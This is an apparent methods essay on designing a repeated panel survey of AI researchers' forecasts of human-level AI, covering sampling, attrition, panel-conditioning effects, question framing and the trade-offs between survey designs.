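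The Forecasting Research Institute's panel recruits prominent experts whom policymakers might consult (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). A panel meant to explain the AI Impacts series should instead draw on authors at the same six venues as that series, and add staff of frontier AI companies who no longer publish there.

Some groups need extra recruits, including researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia, who were scarce among those who returned in 2019. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts that Murphy and colleagues set out to represent, but only 8% of the respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, made up 14% of those experts but 28% of the respondents. Reweighting for these differences did not change the overall results much. That is reassuring about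 the level of the forecasts, but some groups could still revise their forecasts differently from everyone else.

### What anonymity promises allow

AI Impacts' 2022 promise of anonymity applied to the dataset it would release, so, taken literally, it allows AI Impacts to keep a private link between names and answers. AI Impacts must have kept some such records, because in 2022 it took email addresses from its earlier survey and knew which questions the returning participants had answered.

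Still, a respondent may have understood the promise more broadly, and each round's consent wording needs checking. The safest course is for AI Impacts to ask the 2023 respondents for permission to compare their new answers with their old ones. It should also record how many refuse, since people who dislike having their predictions tracked may revise them differently from those who agree.

Publishing linked answers makes respondents easier to identify than publishing a single round does. The venues list their authors by name, so an outsider already knows roughly who was eligible. Suppose the data for a panel of 600 people records five regions, five career stages, two sectors and two genders. That makes 100 combinations with an average of six members each, and some will contain only one person. Anyone who learned one of a member's answers could also use it to find the rest of that member's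 answers. AI Impacts could publish only broad categories and keep the full file in-house, where it would run outside analysts' code for them.

### How many people

Let σ be the standard deviation of the answers in each round, n the number of people per round, and ρ the correlation between one person's answers in the two rounds. The variance of the change in the average is

separate samples: 2σ²/n

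the same people twice: 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

Each round's average has a variance of σ²/n, and with separate samples the variance of the change between rounds is the sum of the two. When the same people answer twice, someone who tends to give high probabilities gives them both times, so that part of the variation cancels out of the change.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the change must be 2.80 standard errors. For a change of d points, the analyst therefore needs n = 2.80² × 2σ²(1 − ρ)/d². With a standard deviation of 30 points and a change of 5 points, this gives the following numbers:

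| Design | People needed per round |
|---|---|
| Separate samples | 564 |
| Same people, ρ = 0.5 | 282 |
| Same people, ρ = 0.7 | 169 |
| Same people, ρ = 0.9 | 56 |

The correlation in the last row is too high to plan for. If each answer contains a random error of 10 points, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.89 even when nobody's belief changes. Real changes in belief lower it further, and the rounds may be years apart. A correlation of 0.7 is a reasonable guess, and AI Impacts could replace it with an estimate from the people it has already matched.

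The two framings give such different forecasts that an analyst will want to test each one separately, which doubles the number of panel members she needs from 169 to 338. If a third of the members will leave, she must recruit about 507. By the same formula, the 240 people whom AI Impacts might recover for HLMI would let her detect a change as small as 4.2 points in their combined average, or 5.9 points within each framing. With the 76 computer scientists in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, she could detect a change of about 7.5 points, and fewer of them will have answered any given pair of waves.

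Beyond a few hundred people, extra members add little. With 338 linked people, the sampling error is about 1.3 points, probably much less than the variation from common news. Money for another 500 members would be better spent on more rounds and a wider range of questions.

### How often to ask

Frequent rounds make it easier to tell which event changed people's minds, but they can also lead people to drop out. NIMLAS (2026), a University of Michigan group that works on long-running studies, lists the frequency of rounds, the burden on participants, earlier non-response and a weak bond with the study among the features associated with attrition, the loss of panel members between rounds.

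Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing their monthly survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by 4% between the second and third. If the number had kept falling by 4% a month, about 60% of the experts would have remained by the eighth wave. About two-thirds of the experts and superforecasters together did remain. The comparison is rough because the second figure includes superforecasters, but it suggests that most of the dropout happens at the start.

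Payment helps. The institute gives experts $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 each, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on one. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* describes less generous terms for people who forecast the results of social science research. Members receive $200 per half-year and must complete at least 80% of the surveys, roughly 15 to 25 projects. Such a threshold gives people a reason to keep going, but only until they have missed too many surveys to meet it. At the institute's rate per survey, paying 600 researchers to answer twice a year would cost about $200,000 annually.

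Two rounds a year seem a sensible compromise. To separate the effects of different pieces of news, the organisers could randomly divide the members into 26 groups and survey one group each week. Each member would then answer every six months, but some answers would arrive every week. Economists use differences in when people answer to measure the effects of events. Binder, Campbell and Ryngaert cite a survey of German economics professors a few days before and after Russia invaded Ukraine, in which those who answered afterwards expected higher inflation. Researchers must usually choose survey days in advance, so Binder and colleagues instead use the daily responses to a monthly household survey.

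With 600 members, about 92 would answer in the four weeks before a major model release and another 92 in the four weeks after. Comparing the two groups' answers gives a standard error of 4.4 points. Comparing their changes since the previous round lowers it to about 3.4, if ρ is 0.7. The method could then detect only jumps of about 10 points or more, which is about as much as forecasts moved in all of 2023.

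### When attrition matters

A panel can lose members and still provide a valid test of rational updating. If members leave because they are busy or have always found the questions silly, their reasons do not depend on the next round's news. The revisions of those who stay should therefore still average zero if they update rationally, though the result applies only to this narrower group.

The bias appears when news makes people leave the panel. Suppose 300 members answer one round, and news over the next six months raises half of their forecasts by 10 points and lowers the other half by 10. The average revision is zero. If a fifth of those whose forecasts fell lose interest in AI and stop answering, the remaining 270 show an average rise of 1.1 points. This could happen in every round, and the small rises would look like a steady drift towards earlier dates.

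An analyst can't measure the revisions of researchers who drop out of the panel, so she should ask them for one final forecast. Someone who refuses another full questionnaire might still give a probability of HLMI by 2047 for $50. She could offer a random subset more money to find out how much the missing revisions differ from the observed ones.

### When the survey changes its members

Answering a question may lead a researcher to think and read about it and return with a different view. Such effects of past participation on people's answers are called panel conditioning, and surveys of household inflation forecasts show how large they can be.

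The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys about 1,300 people each month, about 150 of them new. Each person may take part for up to twelve months in a row. Kim and Binder, in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, found that respondents lowered their forecast of the next year's inflation by 1.2 percentage points on average after the first interview. By the twelfth, their forecasts were 2.6 points lower than at the start, and their uncertainty had fallen by 34%.

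Consumers usually overestimate inflation, so these revisions made their forecasts more accurate. But anyone who knew the pattern could have predicted the revisions. A panel of AI researchers with the same effect would show predictable updating that its own questionnaire had caused.

Kim and Binder separated conditioning from real news by comparing people with different numbers of interviews behind them. New and experienced respondents in the same month live through the same events. In simplified form, their regression is

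answer = person's usual level + effect of the date + effect of the number of interviews + error

The first term removes lasting differences between people, the second removes whatever affected everyone at that time, and the third measures conditioning. Kim and Binder used only respondents who completed all twelve interviews, because otherwise a change in who remained could be mistaken for a change in what people thought. They found similar effects among people who skipped months and among those who took part no more than six times.

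If conditioning lowers everyone's forecast by the same amount at each interview, the regression cannot distinguish it from a steady trend in the news, because a person's number of interviews equals the current date minus the date she joined, apart from skipped rounds. Kim and Binder tried several ways around this problem, such as using effects for quarters instead of months, and their estimates barely changed. They suggest that stable inflation may be one reason. The problem matters more for AI, because researchers' forecasts may well have a steady trend, and that trend is what we want to test.

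Random entry dates would solve the problem. The organisers would randomly split one list of researchers into two groups, survey group A now, and survey both groups in the next round. Suppose A's average probability rises from 40% to 52%, while B, answering for the first time, averages 48%. About 8 points of A's increase would then reflect a change in the field's views, and the other 4 would come from having answered before. To keep dropouts from distorting this comparison, the analyst should include only people in each group who answer at least twice. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the 4-point difference would be about ±4.2 points. Reducing it to ±3 would take 768 people in each group.

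Subtracting a fixed correction for panel conditioning won't work, because the effect of repeated questioning changes with the news. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, new respondents to the New York Fed's survey expected inflation of 11.5%, while repeat respondents expected 2.4%. When oil prices fell in 2014, new respondents' forecasts reacted about 50% more strongly to petrol prices than those of the most experienced respondents. Repeated questioning had changed how people responded to events, as well as what they believed.

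*What's Happening with Inflation Expectations* (2025) concludes that answers after a person's first wave are no longer representative and that analysts should not use them. This is sound advice for measuring what the public thinks, but it would not work for studying revisions, which can't be observed until the second wave. Kim and Binder themselves want to keep the panel element.

It is hard to guess how strongly AI researchers would react to being surveyed. Kim and Binder found small effects among people who already understood inflation, so the effects may also be small among AI researchers, who know their field. But the effect was largest among people who began with the most uncertainty. A respondent in the most uncertain quarter lowered her forecast by 2.2 points after one interview. Few AI researchers have thought much about when HLMI will arrive, so they may resemble uncertain consumers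 more than their expertise would suggest.

Longer gaps between interviews seem to help. The University of Michigan interviews people at most twice, six months apart, and repeat respondents' forecasts average only 0.3 points lower than those of new respondents. Differences between the two surveys may explain part of the contrast, but the contrast is still another argument against asking about HLMI every month.

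Respondents may also get better at putting their beliefs into numbers, in which case their later answers would reflect those beliefs more accurately. Kim and Binder think learning is more likely but can't rule this out. A panel that measures each belief twice per round could help distinguish the two explanations. If members are only becoming better at answering, the two answers within a round should move closer together over time. The organisers should also ask what members have read about timelines since the last round.

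### Which questions to ask

The core question should name a date, such as the probability of HLMI by the end of 2047, and its wording should never change. Each member should also see the same framing in every survey, because switching it would change her answer even if her belief stayed the same. A member of the 2019 team, commenting on *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), says that returning respondents in 2019 received exactly the questions they had seen in 2016, including those on milestones. If so, a change in wording cannot explain why some of them gave longer times for the milestones in 2019.

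People who answered in 2023 pose a difficulty because their questions counted years from the survey. For HLMI, the fixed-years questions referred to October 2033, 2043 and 2063, so AI Impacts can ask that group about those dates again and compare the answers directly, without fitted curves. A researcher in the fixed-probabilities group should answer her old question again. The analyst should then use curves fitted to her new answers to find the probability she now gives HLMI by the year to which she first gave a 50% chance. Asking her for that probability directly would change the framing, which might lower her answer by itself.

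Some survey questions should resolve within a year or two. HLMI forecasts alone cannot separate faulty updating from a mistaken prior about the pace of AI, but short-term forecasts can reveal such a prior. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best accuracy in 2026 on a benchmark of hard programming problems would be 14%. Actual performance exceeded most of that panel's near-term forecasts.

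In another case, the spring 2026 forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with more than seven months left in the year.

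If members regularly underestimate short-term progress, a mistaken shared prior could explain a series of HLMI revisions towards earlier dates. The short-term questions should cover robotics, mathematics and other areas as well as programming, because one strong AI model can make twenty similar forecasts wrong at once. Short-term questions also make it possible to reward accuracy. Murphy and colleagues award prizes under proper scoring rules, which pay a forecaster most, on average, when she states what she believes. A prize for forecasting whether HLMI will arrive by 2047 would come too late to motivate her.

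Members should also give a reason for each revision. A member should first answer without seeing her previous forecast, so that she does not copy it. The questionnaire can then show her the old answer and ask whether her view has changed, and why. She might name a model release or an argument, or say that she misread the question last time. The answer she gives before seeing her old forecast measures the noise in her answers, and her explanation helps the analyst separate real revisions from mistakes. People are not always right about why they changed their minds, so the reasons should supplement the numerical tests. One or two sentences per question would be enough. Experts in the institute's panel write 92 words on average, which is a lot to ask of someone earning $50.

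### How to replace leavers

The organisers should replace members who leave with people drawn at random from the latest survey of the field. Murphy and colleagues let people recommend others, which added 172 invitees, but the people a member recommends may share her opinions. A new member's first answer counts towards the average immediately, but she enters the analysis of revisions only after her second answer. If the analyst treated her first answer as a revision of the departed member's last one, the composition effect would return.

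People who miss one round should still get an invitation to the next. Their revision then covers a year instead of six months, but most of the tests still work with the longer gap.

### Three designs compared

| Design | Example | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|
| Pure panel, the same people throughout | RAND's poll for the 2012 American presidential election | How do individuals revise over many rounds? |
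| Rotating panel, with members joining and leaving on a schedule | New York Fed, Michigan | How is the average changing from month to month, and how much does repeated questioning affect it? |
| Fresh cross-section with a re-contacted subsample | AI Impacts in 2022 | What does the field think now, and did the change come from people changing their minds? |

Kapteyn, Meijer and Weerman (2014), in *Methodology of the RAND Continuous 2012 Presidential Election Poll*, asked the same people repeatedly for the percent chance that they would vote for each candidate, so changes in the results came from people changing their minds, not from differences between samples. But the population of AI researchers changes more over five years than an electorate does over one campaign, and a panel recruited in 2023 with no later additions would contain nobody who entered the field after that.

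In a rotating panel, the tests an analyst can run depend on how long members stay. With Michigan's two interviews, an analyst can run the starting-belief test but not the test of successive revisions.

Besides including newcomers, a fresh cross-section avoids the influence of earlier rounds on respondents' answers. It also takes less of people's time than a panel and intrudes less on their privacy. It estimates the average opinion over several rounds more precisely, because new people bring new information. With 400 people in each of two rounds, the standard error of the two-round average is 1.1 points if the samples are separate, and 1.4 if the same people answer twice and ρ is 0.7.

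The mixed design is the best choice for AI timelines. Kim and Binder recommend something similar for central banks, which could recruit more new people in each wave and invite only some of them back. AI Impacts would continue its survey of the whole field, and a random subset of respondents would join the panel. Suppose 1,000 people answer the HLMI question in each of two rounds, and 400 of them answer in both. Those 400 alone give an estimate of the change with a standard error of 1.2 points, and the other 600 in each round give one with an error of 1.7. Weighting the two estimates by their precision reduces the error to about 1.0, compared with 1.3 for two separate samples.

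If the two estimates differ by much more than their errors can explain, the mix of respondents has changed as well as their opinions, or repeated questioning has affected the panel. Everyone invited to join has already answered once, so AI Impacts can also compare the first forecasts of people who accept with those of people who decline.
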